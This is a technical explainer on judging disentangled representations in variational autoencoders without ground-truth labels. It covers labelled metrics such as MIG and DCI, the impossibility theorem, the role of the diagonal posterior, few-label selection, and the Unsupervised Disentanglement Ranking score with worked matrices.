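# Judging disentangled representations without ground-truth labels

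## What is being scored, and how a score without labels is checked

In representation learning, a neural network learns to turn raw inputs, such as images, into short vectors that other programs can use. Each number in such a vector is a latent dimension. A representation is disentangled when each latent dimension responds to exactly one underlying property of the data. For photographs of a ball, a disentangled representation would have one number for the ball's size and another for its left-right position, so moving the ball sideways would not change the size number.

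People want disentangled representations so that they can read them, change one property at a time, and ignore the dimensions irrelevant to a task. It is hard to check whether a network has learned one, because the standard measurements compare the latent dimensions with the true properties of every input, and datasets other than artificial ones rarely record those properties. Label-free scores are meant to work without that record. They are also needed for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a combination of many learned directions, because nobody has ground-truth labels for those directions.

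### A toy world with five factors

A common test bed is dSprites, a 2017 dataset of small images, each showing one flat shape on a blank background. Five properties determine each image: the shape (3 kinds), its size (6 values), its rotation (40), and its horizontal and vertical positions (32 each). The dataset has one image for every combination, 737,280 in all. Each image was generated from chosen values of these properties, so the values are known. Such properties are called ground-truth factors.

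The networks under test are mostly variational autoencoders, or VAEs. The encoder half of a VAE turns an image into a few latent dimensions (ten, in the large studies). For each dimension it outputs a mean and a variance, which together describe a bell curve. The decoder half takes one random draw from each curve and rebuilds the image from the draws. Training maximises this quantity, averaged over the images x:

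E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns the original image a high probability given the draws z. The right-hand part, the KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term, measures how far the encoder's curves q(z|x) lie from a fixed standard curve p(z) with mean 0 and variance 1. A dimension that stays on the standard curve for every image adds nothing to the KL term but carries no information about the image. To carry information it has to leave the standard curve, and β sets how large the penalty for leaving is. With β = 1, this is the formula of the ordinary VAE. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues proposed raising β above 1, which gives the beta-VAE.

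*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual explanation of why this might help. A higher β limits how much information the latent dimensions can carry, and factors that affect the picture differently tend to end up in separate dimensions. For instance, moving a sprite typically changes more pixels than resizing it. But the formula has no term for position or size, and a 2018 impossibility theorem shows that finding the factors can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the model and the data.

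Ideally, a VAE trained on dSprites would give one dimension to each of the five factors and leave its other five dimensions unused. In an entangled model, the same dimension might rise both when the shape moves right and when it grows. A person can see the difference in a latent traversal, a row of decoded images in which one latent dimension varies and the others stay fixed. Inspecting traversals by eye is practical for a handful of models but not for thousands.

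The definition requires each dimension to respond to a single factor, but it allows a factor to occupy more than one dimension. For example, if one number stores an angle of rotation, that number jumps at the end of a full turn, whereas the angle's sine and cosine together change smoothly. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) use "modularity" to mean that each dimension serves one factor, and "compactness" to mean that each factor fits in few dimensions. They argue that compactness matters less in many applications.

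### Where the labels enter

Four labelled metrics recur in the literature, and each needs the factor values at some point.

- The beta-VAE score starts from pairs of images that share the value of one factor, say size, and differ at random in everything else. A linear classifier looks at the differences between their latent vectors and predicts which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score.
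- The FactorVAE score also fixes one factor across a batch of images. It finds the latent dimension that varies least within the batch and measures how reliably that dimension identifies the fixed factor.
- The mutual information gap, or MIG, takes each factor in turn and computes how much information every latent dimension carries about it. The score is the average gap between the best and the second-best dimension, as a fraction of the factor's entropy.
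- The DCI score (the "disentanglement" part of a three-part measure) comes from models that predict each factor from the latent dimensions. It is high when each dimension is useful for predicting only one factor.

The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores require a dataset that lets one draw images with chosen factor values. MIG and DCI need only a sample of images labelled with their factor values. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues used 10,000 such images to compute MIG in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

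### Missing labels, and labels that impose a choice

Real data rarely comes with this information. The 3D Cars dataset, a standard benchmark, has labels for 199 car models and 24 viewing angles but none for colour, although colour varies from car to car. Often it is not even clear what the factors are. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, expect this problem to be worst for data that people cannot interpret as easily as images. Real factors also tend to be correlated. In an example from Carbonneau and colleagues, a collection of fruit pictures varies in type and colour, which are different ideas, but colour depends heavily on type, so a dimension that tracks one will partly track the other.

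Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, still describe fully labelled datasets as scarce. They propose using vision-language models, which take in images and text together, to list the factors in a video collection and label them, and they present this as an early step. These labels are one model's estimates, so any metric computed from them inherits that model's errors. Other authors use factors that their equipment already records. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on robot learning, has an appendix on "label-free" disentanglement metrics, but the scores in it are MIG, DCI and a relative of MIG. These are labelled metrics, because they are computed against seven known quantities, six for the end of the robot's arm and one for its gripper.

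Even when labels exist, a labelled metric compares the representation with only one list of factors, and other lists may describe the data equally well. Duan and colleagues give the example of colour. A dataset's labels might record the amounts of red, green and blue, while a VAE trained on it learns hue and saturation, one dimension for each. Changing the hue changes red, green and blue together, so against these labels the hue dimension mixes factors and the model scores badly. The same model would score well if the labels were hue and saturation.

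The same problem arises with factors other than colour. *How Not to Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke) uses a dataset of rectangles, which can be described by length and width or by area and proportions. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes an electrical circuit by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A representation that holds only temperature and current has therefore lost nothing, yet every metric the paper examines treats the two missing quantities as a real loss. Which list of factors is appropriate depends on what someone wants to do with the representation, and can't be determined from the representation alone.

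When a label-free score and a labelled metric disagree about a model, the fault may lie with the labels. A stated advantage of Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a label-free score based on agreement between separately trained models, is that it assumes no single correct list of factors.

### The rank-correlation check

Researchers check a label-free score on toy data, where they know the factors. They train many models on a dataset such as dSprites, varying the method, settings such as β, and the seed, which sets the random starting point of a training run. They then rank the models by the label-free score and by a labelled metric, and compare the two rankings. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models for their 2018 study, using six methods, six settings per method, 50 seeds and seven datasets, and Duan and colleagues evaluated 5,400 for UDR.

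Only the order matters, because two scores can run over quite different ranges and still agree on which models are better. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, with d the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Take five models and suppose the two scores rank them like this:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
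| Rank by labelled metric | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by label-free score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| d² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The label-free score has swapped two pairs of neighbours and got the rest right. If it had instead put model A last and kept B, C, D and E in their correct order, the squared differences would add up to 20 and the correlation would be 0, so one badly misplaced model can hide an otherwise correct ranking. A small sample can also make a worthless score look good. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a score that ranked the models at random would do this well about one time in fifteen.

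A good result on dSprites shows that the score works on that dataset, but using it on photographs assumes that it works there too. Nobody can test that assumption directly, because the test would need the missing labels. Duan and colleagues advise anyone who applies UDR to a new kind of model to repeat the check on toy datasets first, and to look at latent traversals of both high-scoring and low-scoring models.

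### Choosing a setting and choosing a model

People use these scores to choose a hyperparameter setting or to choose a single trained model, and a score may be suitable for only one of these uses. To choose a hyperparameter such as β, one trains several seeds at each value and keeps the value with the best median score, so the noise in individual scores largely averages out. Choosing a single trained model requires a score that is accurate for that particular run.

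The second job matters because the seed has a large effect. When Locatello and colleagues tried to predict the labelled scores of their models, the training method explained 37% of the variance on average, and the method together with its regularisation strength (β for a beta-VAE) explained 59%. They attribute the rest to the seed. In many cases a lucky run at a poor setting beat an unlucky run at a good one, so someone who has found the best β still has to choose among runs that vary widely in quality.

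Borrowing settings from labelled data does not solve this problem. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues chose a setting on one dataset and applied it to another. The chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model in 59.6% of trials when the metric stayed the same, and in 52.7%, little better than chance, when the metric changed too.

The distinction also affects how to read a reported rank correlation. Suppose the models in the check span six values of β, and a label-free score can only tell low β from high β. If disentanglement improves with β on that dataset, the correlation over all the models may be fairly high, but the score would be useless for choosing among 50 seeds at a single β. A correlation is evidence that a score works for model selection only if the check includes many models that differ only in seed and also tests the ordering within those groups.

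### How much agreement to expect

A label-free score's rank correlation with labelled metrics should be judged against how well those metrics agree with each other. Duan and colleagues computed this agreement for the beta-VAE, FactorVAE, MIG and DCI scores, over three classes of model and two toy datasets, and found an average rank correlation of 0.67 ± 0.2. A label-free score that reproduced the DCI ordering perfectly would therefore be expected to correlate at only about 0.67 with the other three. A score with a correlation near 0.6 agrees with the labelled metrics almost as well as they agree among themselves, and no score can come close to 1 against all four at once.

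The 0.67 rank correlation is a loose benchmark, and it probably overstates how well the labelled metrics agree. In the 2018 and 2020 studies by Locatello and colleagues, most labelled metrics correlated strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other datasets. Carbonneau and colleagues trained beta-VAEs at 36 settings on two of the harder datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB, and ranked the results with many metrics. Agreement between the metrics was often weak and sometimes negative, though the study used Kendall's rank statistic, so its numbers are not directly comparable with 0.67.

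The metrics disagree partly because it is unsettled whether a representation should be compact. When Carbonneau and colleagues built an artificial representation that stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, MIG gave it 0.0 because two dimensions shared the information about each angle, while one version of DCI's disentanglement score gave it 1.0. Trained models show a milder form of the same disagreement. In one pair chosen by Locatello and colleagues, the first model had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, and the second had 0.33 and 0.94. The researchers tentatively preferred the second model, which had the higher DCI score, after looking at the traversals.

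Labelled metrics sometimes give plainly wrong scores. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a representation in which all three latent dimensions are weighted sums of all three factors, about as entangled as one could make it, and it received a perfect FactorVAE score. They also constructed one with 11 factors in which each dimension gives 80% of its predictive weight to its own factor and 2% to each of the others, yet its DCI score is only 0.6. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, a representation that had dropped nine of ten factors received a perfect DCI disentanglement score. A label-free score that ranked this representation low would be better for doing so, even though its correlation with DCI would fall. Comparing a new score with several labelled metrics, and examining the individual models on which they disagree, is therefore more informative than any single correlation.

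## What theory and training losses can reveal

Training a VAE produces several numbers that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the KL term. A theorem rules out a general link between better training loss and better disentanglement, and the largest experiment on the question found no dependable link in practice. Judging disentanglement without labels therefore requires other scores.

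### Why fit cannot identify the factors

Suppose two independent factors generate every image in a collection: a sprite's size a and its horizontal position b, each on a scale that gives it a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Define two new variables:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2

Suppose a and b are independent standard normal variables, and rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns them into u and v. The joint density of a and b depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged. So u and v are also independent standard normal variables. For any decoder that generates images from a and b, there is therefore another that takes u and v, rotates them back and generates the same images with the same probabilities.

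In the twin, each latent dimension mixes size and position. A sprite with a = 1 and b = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. If it moves to b = −1 without changing size, u becomes 0 and v becomes −1.41, so a change in position alone changes both dimensions. Yet both models give the data the same probability, reconstruct it equally well, and have independent latent dimensions, so no score based on fit or test for independence can distinguish them.

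Locatello and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, Gaussian or not, has infinitely many one-to-one maps that keep the joint distribution the same and make every new variable depend on every old factor. To build such a map, the proof uses each factor's cumulative distribution to convert it to a uniform variable, converts that to a standard normal variable, applies a rotation that mixes all the dimensions, and then reverses the conversions. For two uniform factors that both equal 0.84, the normal values are 1 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives 1.41 and 0, and the conversion back gives 0.92 and 0.50.

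The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, but real data may have structure that a learner can exploit. A label-free score can benefit from that structure only if it uses something that changes when the latent dimensions rotate.

### Training losses as scores

The experiment in the same study tested whether the usual losses help anyway. Every model used the same convolutional network and trained for 300,000 steps. The beta-VAE and the five other methods all modify the VAE's loss. AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information through as training proceeds. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE penalise total correlation, a measure of dependence between the latent dimensions that is zero when they are independent. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariances between dimensions towards zero.

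For each model, the researchers computed four quantities without labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the total correlation, and the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the VAE's training objective with β = 1. On every dataset, they compared the model ranking by each quantity with the rankings by six metrics that use labels. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that choosing models this way is unlikely to work.

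Total correlation measures dependence between dimensions, which several of the methods aim directly to reduce. But these methods mostly act on the encoder's random draws, whereas the labelled metrics use the encoder's means as the representation. In the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation of the draws but raised that of the means.

The encoder's noise can produce this gap between the draws and the means. The noise is independent across dimensions, so it adds to each dimension's variance but not to the covariance between them. For example, if the draws from two dimensions each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.1, their correlation is 0.1. If noise supplies 0.8 of each variance, the means have variance 0.2 and the same covariance, so their correlation is 0.5. DIP-VAE-I, which acts on the means directly, kept their total correlation low. But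 even a total correlation of zero would not show that a representation is disentangled, because the rotated Gaussians also have a total correlation of zero.

### Seeds, settings and transfer

The 59% of variance that the method and its regularisation strength explain together is an average, and it hides large differences between datasets. For MIG the shares were:

| Dataset | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
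|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 71% | 88% | 12% |
| Color-dSprites | 26% | 76% | 24% |
| dSprites | 26% | 72% | 28% |
| Scream-dSprites | 45% | 66% | 34% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 59% | 41% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 59% | 41% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 11% | 29% | 71% |

A label-free score that only picked out good settings would account for most of the variation in disentanglement on SmallNORB. It would account for little on Noisy-dSprites, where random noise fills the background of each image, because most of the variation there is between runs that share a setting.

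In the 2018 study, choosing a setting on one dataset for use on another worked poorly. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which differ only in the colour of the shapes. The study also tested the easier case of reusing a setting on the same dataset with a new seed. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the metric stayed the same and in 62.6% when it changed, but achieving the 80.7% figure requires labels for the dataset of interest. The 2020 version of the study by Locatello and colleagues added a dataset of real robot-arm images and reached the same conclusions.

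These results cover convolutional VAEs on mostly synthetic images, with independent and evenly distributed factors. They show that four simple quantities failed, but a better score could still exist. *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019), a summary by one of the researchers, still listed finding a selection rule that works across datasets as a key open problem.

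### How a VAE can prefer certain axes

If fit can't single out the right axes, it is surprising that beta-VAEs find them as often as they do. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this to a simplification in the encoder. For each image, the encoder outputs one variance per latent dimension and no covariances between dimensions. VAE designers probably adopted this "diagonal posterior" because it is easy to compute. The noise therefore forms an ellipse whose axes line up with the latent dimensions. A rotated model would need a tilted ellipse, which the encoder can't produce. The loss used in training can therefore differ between the original and rotated models, even though the idealised objective is the same for both.

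The argument uses the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when a given latent dimension moves slightly. Each column describes the effect of one latent dimension on the picture. Two columns are orthogonal when the products of their matching entries add up to zero, which means the two dimensions change the picture in perpendicular directions.

Noise in the latent dimensions blurs the reconstruction, but the KL term penalizes reducing that noise. For dimensions in use, the penalty depends on the variances almost entirely through the sum of their logarithms. If the penalty is held constant, the product of the variances is also constant, so reducing the noise in one dimension requires increasing it in another. The loss is lowest when the dimension with the largest effect on the picture has the least noise.

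Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with two latent dimensions and three outputs:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

The columns of the decoder matrix have squared lengths 16 + 9 + 25 = 50 and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so noise with variance s in x and t in y adds an average squared error of 50s + 3t. If the product st has to equal 1, the smallest possible error is 2√150, about 24.5, with s near 0.24 and t near 4.1. Rotating the latent dimensions by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to compensate changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the smallest possible error to about 52.4. The two models would reconstruct every input equally well without noise, but with noise the rotated model's smallest possible error is more than twice as large.

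The original columns are not quite orthogonal, since their dot product is 4 − 3 − 5 = −4. A rotation of about 5 degrees makes them orthogonal and lowers the error to about 23.2, the minimum over all rotations. The general proof uses the same logic. The smallest achievable error grows with the product of the column lengths, and among all rotations of a decoder, those with orthogonal columns make that product smallest. For a linear decoder, these columns point in the directions of greatest variance, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds.

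As a control, the researchers gave a beta-VAE an encoder with full covariances, which removes the preference for any particular axes. On dSprites its average score on a variant of MIG was 0.12, against 0.33 for the ordinary beta-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder without noise. They also measured how far each decoder was from having orthogonal columns. Among repeated runs of the same beta-VAE on dSprites, the decoders closer to orthogonality had higher labelled scores. Measuring that distance needs no labels, and it differs between seeds, so it is a candidate label-free score. The evidence for it is thin because it comes from a single dataset and the runs lasted 10, 30 or 50 passes through the data, so longer training may have improved both orthogonality and the labelled scores.

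The explanation needs several things to hold:

- Each latent dimension must be either almost unused or almost free of noise. This seems safe: the simplified KL term that follows from it stayed within 3% of the exact one for at least 90% of training on all five datasets tested.
- The reconstruction loss must be close to a squared error, and the decoder close to linear over the range of the noise.
- The dimensions must differ in the size of their effects. For a round spot, moving right and moving up change the picture by equal amounts, so diagonal axes are as good as horizontal and vertical ones and the loss can't choose between them.
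- The true factors must themselves change the picture in orthogonal directions. The proof covers only the columns of the decoder, so this is an assumption about the data.

The argument also gives a reason to expect UDR to work, since models trained from different seeds can learn the same axes only if something in training favours those axes.

### Assumptions that do fix the factors

Rolínek and colleagues describe a tendency in training. An identifiability result is stronger because it gives conditions under which any two models that fit the data perfectly must have the same latent dimensions, apart from their order and the scale of each.

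*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves such a result when the Jacobian of the map from factors to data has orthogonal columns at every point, under some technical smoothness conditions. Orthogonality alone is not enough, so the proof also needs a condition on the factors. One version requires them to be independent, with at most one Gaussian among them, which excludes the rotated pair of Gaussians. The other allows correlated factors but requires every combination of their values to be possible. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated but meet this requirement, because a room on a mountain can be heated.

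A ball's position on a field illustrates this condition. The position can be described by two straight coordinates or by distance and angle from a point, and both descriptions give a Jacobian with orthogonal columns. On a rectangular field, every pair of straight coordinates is possible, but the largest possible distance depends on the angle, so the condition selects the straight coordinates. On a circular field, it would seem to favour distance and angle from the centre, except at the centre itself, where the angle is undefined. The shape of the data therefore determines which coordinates count as the factors, and these may not be the ones a person would choose.

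Simon and colleagues tested the theory with 720 normalizing flows, networks that model a distribution through an invertible map, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The models fitted the data about equally well, but those without an orthogonality penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with the penalty did much better and often recovered the factors almost perfectly. The data were built to meet the theory's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show that it holds for photographs.

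In its image experiments, the paper replaced the diagonal posterior of a beta-VAE with a more flexible one. All five label-based metrics, averaged over ten seeds, fell on both datasets. The DCI score, for example, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. The paper presents its theory as a challenge to the impossibility theorem, but the two are compatible because the theory's added assumptions exclude the rotated twins that the theorem relies on.

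Another approach assumes neither independence nor orthogonality. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 theorem that allows any smooth map from factors to data with a smooth inverse, but assumes that the probability density of the factors jumps at certain values of each factor, whatever the values of the others. For example, sprites below a certain size might be common and larger ones rare, at every position. A smooth map can bend the edge where the density jumps but can't remove it, so a learner can search for latent dimensions in which these edges run straight along the axes. If those dimensions are rotated by 45 degrees, the jump disappears from the distribution of each single dimension.

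Because these assumptions are weaker, the theorem guarantees only that we can recover which interval between jumps a value falls into, not its exact position within that interval. Barin Pacela and colleagues based a training penalty called Cliff on this idea, and report that it beat the methods they compared it with on all their disentanglement benchmarks.

All these results imply that the reliability of label-free evaluation depends on the data. A user can measure whether a trained decoder has orthogonal columns or whether its latent dimensions show sharp steps, but can't check without labels whether the factors of interest have those properties. A score based on either property will mislead when the factors lack it.

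### Selecting with a hundred labels

When people can recognise the factors, a small labelled sample avoids much of this difficulty, because the theorem applies only when the learner sees no factor values. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained 23,040 VAEs without labels on four datasets. They then used only 100 or 1,000 labelled images to rank the models by MIG, DCI and SAP, a related metric that compares how well single dimensions predict a factor. They checked these rankings against metrics computed on 10,000 fresh labelled images.

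A hundred labels, or 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D, were enough to choose good models with MIG or DCI. On dSprites, rankings by these two scores correlated well with every metric computed with all the labels except modularity. SAP did worse because it has to train a classifier for each factor, and a hundred examples are too few when a factor has more than 180 possible values, as car type does. With 1,000 labels, SAP improved considerably, and MIG and DCI only slightly.

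The labels could also be rough. The researchers tried three kinds of imperfect label:

- Grouping each factor's values into at most five bins did no visible harm, and it helped SAP.
- Giving each label a 10% chance of being random lowered the correlations only slightly.
- Labelling just two of the factors lowered them more, though they stayed high.

Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. Their groups of 36 models covered six settings with six seeds each, so the correlations don't show separately how well a hundred labels distinguish runs at the same setting.

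The same labels can help more if they are used during training. Models trained with an added loss term that ties latent dimensions to the labelled factors beat models that used the labels only for selection in 70.5% of trials with 100 exact labels, 64.8% with binned labels, and 67.5% with noisy ones. When only two factors were labelled, the two approaches tied at 100 labels, and training on the labels won 62.6% of trials at 1,000.

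All four datasets consist of simple images whose factors a person could easily name. Labelling them might take an afternoon, so a label-free score saves little work. Label-free scores are more useful where nobody knows which factors to label, as with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a language model.

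## Agreement between models trained from different seeds

Duan and colleagues introduced UDR in 2019 to evaluate models without labels for the factors. It rates each model by how closely its latent dimensions match those of the same network trained from other seeds. Researchers have since used UDR to choose models of faces for brain research and as a baseline for newer label-free scores.

### Why agreement might indicate disentanglement

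The premise is that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones differ from one another. If that is true, agreement between seeds is evidence of disentanglement, because runs that fail to disentangle are unlikely to fail in the same way.

The claim that disentangled models are alike rests on Rolínek and colleagues' argument that training favours certain axes. If it does, successful runs should learn the same latent dimensions, apart from order and sign. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory to support the claim that entangled models differ. They rely mostly on experiments in which networks with the same architecture, settings and task reached similar performance with different internal representations.

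Rolínek and colleagues had tested their theory only on the beta-VAE, so Duan and colleagues looked for signs that it holds for the other five methods. The theory requires a VAE to leave unneeded latent dimensions unused. Every method except DIP-VAE-I did so, with about three of the ten dimensions unused on average. The researchers then drew latent traversals for randomly chosen models with high, medium and low UDR scores. Models scoring above 0.4 had learned nearly the same dimensions, most of which a person could name. Models scoring below 0.3 had dimensions that were hard to interpret and to match with one another. A high UDR score guarantees similarity but not interpretability, so the traversals add evidence that the two go together.

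### The four steps

1. Train several models at each hyperparameter setting, differing only in their seeds.
2. For each model, draw a number P of other models with the same setting.
3. Compare the model with each of them, which gives P pairwise scores.
4. Take the median of these scores as the model's UDR.

Two models that have both learned size and position may keep size in different latent dimensions, and one may use high values for small sprites while the other uses them for large ones. Comparing them therefore starts with a table R that has a row for each latent dimension of the first model and a column for each latent dimension of the second. Both models encode the same images, and each dimension yields a list of means, one per image. The entry R(a, b) measures how closely the list from dimension a follows the list from dimension b, ignoring the sign.

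Duan and colleagues tried two ways of filling the table. The first computes Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists over 1,000 images. This correlation is high whenever one dimension steadily rises or falls as the other rises, even if the relationship is curved. The second uses 10,000 images and predicts each dimension of one model from all the dimensions of the other with Lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The entries are the absolute values of the weights, which lie roughly between 0 and 1 because every dimension is first rescaled to the same spread. They made Lasso the default because it often gives a cleaner table and agreed slightly better with the metrics that use labels.

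The score counts only informative latent dimensions, those whose KL term averages more than 0.01. A dimension whose variance stays at 1 reaches this threshold when its mean varies across images with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Duan and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but unused dimensions usually fall far below it and used ones far above.

The pairwise score then looks for a one-to-one match. For each informative row, take the largest entry, square it and divide by the sum of the row. Do the same for each informative column. Add all the results and divide by the total number of informative dimensions in the two models:

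score = [Σ over rows (max² / sum) + Σ over columns (max² / sum)] / (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of informative dimensions in the two models. The quantity max²/sum is the highest similarity score in a row or column multiplied by its share of that row or column's total. It equals 1 only when a dimension perfectly matches one dimension in the other model and is unrelated to the rest.

### Worked matrices

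Small tables show what scores highly under the formula. In each table, the rows are the informative dimensions of one model and the columns are those of the other.

| Case | Rows of R | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect match | (0.95, 0.05), (0.05, 0.95) | 0.90 |
| Every dimension related to every other | (0.7, 0.7), (0.7, 0.7) | 0.35 |
| Two dimensions that copy the same one | (1, 0), (1, 0) | 0.63 |
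| Two factors matched inside a three-factor model | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 |
| The same wrong axes in both models | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.00 |

In the nearly perfect match, every row and column sums to 1, so each contributes 0.95² = 0.9025, and the average is 0.90. When all the entries are 0.7, each row and column contributes 0.49/1.4 = 0.35. Comparing a model that stores size and position separately with a copy rotated by 45 degrees would produce this second table, because each rotated dimension has a correlation of about 0.7 with both original dimensions.

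The copied dimension shows why the formula uses columns as well as rows. Each row has one perfect partner and contributes 1. The first column's total is split between two rows, so it contributes 0.5, and the second column has no partner, so it contributes 0. The sum is 2.5, which the formula divides by 4 to give 0.625.

If one model has learned two factors and another has learned the same two plus a third, the two rows contribute 2 and the three columns also contribute 2, because the third column matches nothing. The score is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. Dividing by the number of informative dimensions is meant to make the score fair to models that have learned only some of the factors, but it does so only partly. Two models that have both learned only the same two factors score 1 against each other. If most seeds produce such models, a model that has also learned the third factor gets a lower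 score.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness. If two models have both learned the rotated dimensions u and v, the table is the same as for two models that have both learned size and position, and the score is 1. UDR can detect that one model is rotated relative to another but not that both share the same rotation, so it relies entirely on training to make shared rotations unlikely.

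Scores are also hard to compare between models with few informative dimensions and models with many. Suppose two models encode the same independent factors, each with randomly rotated axes. The average pairwise score is about 0.66 with two factors, because two randomly rotated pairs of axes are often nearly aligned, but only about 0.15 with ten. A UDR score of 0.5 would therefore be poor for a two-dimensional representation but far above chance for a ten-dimensional one.

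### Correlation with the labelled metrics

Duan and colleagues evaluated 5,400 models on three datasets. They followed the design of Locatello and colleagues, with six methods, six settings per method and 50 seeds per setting for each dataset. For the two datasets with full labels, dSprites and 3D Shapes, they reused the models from that study. 3D Shapes shows an object in a room and has six factors, including the object's size and shape and the colours of the object, wall and floor. The other 1,800 models were trained on 3D Cars, whose labels are incomplete, so the rank correlations do not cover them.

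The average correlation between UDR and the beta-VAE, FactorVAE, MIG and DCI scores was 0.54 ± 0.06. In an "all-to-all" variant, which compares each model with models from every setting, not just its own, the average was 0.60 ± 0.11. This variant needs many more comparisons, so the researchers limited it to ten seeds per setting, or 60 models per method. Filling the table with Spearman correlations instead of Lasso weights gave almost the same averages, 0.53 and 0.59. These averages are all a little below the average correlation among the four metrics that use labels, which is 0.67 ± 0.2.

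The average hides differences between methods and datasets. These are the correlations with MIG for the Lasso version:

| Method | dSprites, same setting | dSprites, all-to-all | 3D Shapes, same setting | 3D Shapes, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| TC-VAE | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

For TC-VAE (the beta-TCVAE of the previous section), the correlation is twice as high on 3D Shapes as on dSprites when UDR compares models within a setting. The all-to-all variant raises the correlation on dSprites but changes it little on 3D Shapes. The six same-setting values average about 0.65, compared with 0.54 for all four metrics together. UDR's correlation with the other three metrics must therefore average about 0.5.

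A few comparisons per model are enough for a rough ranking. Duan and colleagues varied this number for beta-VAEs on dSprites and measured the correlation with the beta-VAE score. The correlation was 0.51 ± 0.07 with five comparisons, 0.57 ± 0.03 with ten and 0.60 ± 0.03 with twenty. It stayed at 0.61 from thirty onwards, so extra seeds mainly made the result more stable.

UDR also broadly agreed with the labelled metrics on which settings were best when each setting was scored by the median of its 50 seeds. The evidence for using UDR to choose a single model is weaker, because the reported correlations pool all six settings and don't show how well UDR ranks the 50 seeds within a single setting.

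### The disagreement with DCI

UDR's largest disagreement with a labelled metric was with DCI, on beta-VAEs trained on dSprites. Duan and colleagues inspected the traversals of six of these models. Three had a high UDR and a low DCI score, and looked disentangled. Two had a low UDR and a high DCI score, and looked entangled, as did one that scored low on both. The researchers concluded that DCI was at fault.

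They made the same argument against the FactorVAE score, which was almost equal for a TC-VAE (0.774) and a beta-VAE (0.751). The beta-VAE's traversals looked clearly better, and its UDR score was higher, at 0.607 compared with 0.444 for the TC-VAE.

The labelled metrics were plausibly wrong in these cases. Sepliarskaia and colleagues built representations that DCI underrates and others that the FactorVAE score overrates. But the evidence that the metrics were wrong here is a handful of models that the designers of UDR judged by eye.

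Traversals are also biased, because they show what each latent dimension does but not which factors the model failed to learn. A model that has learned position and size but ignores rotation will produce clean rows for position and size, and a viewer who isn't checking for rotation may call it well disentangled. UDR also penalises missing factors only lightly. So when UDR and a labelled metric disagree about an incomplete model, inspecting the traversals will tend to favour UDR, even if the labelled metric is more useful. In a stronger test, people would rate randomly drawn models without seeing their scores, and the researchers would record how many factors each model had captured.

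### Rewarding models that find few factors

Duan and colleagues acknowledge this leniency, which they call an explicitness bias. Models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than models that learn all of them, because current methods tend to give up some factors to separate the rest more cleanly. They argue that a practitioner should look at the number of informative dimensions alongside UDR and choose the most disentangled model for a given number. This is reasonable when a person chooses the model, but it doesn't help when an algorithm optimises UDR directly.

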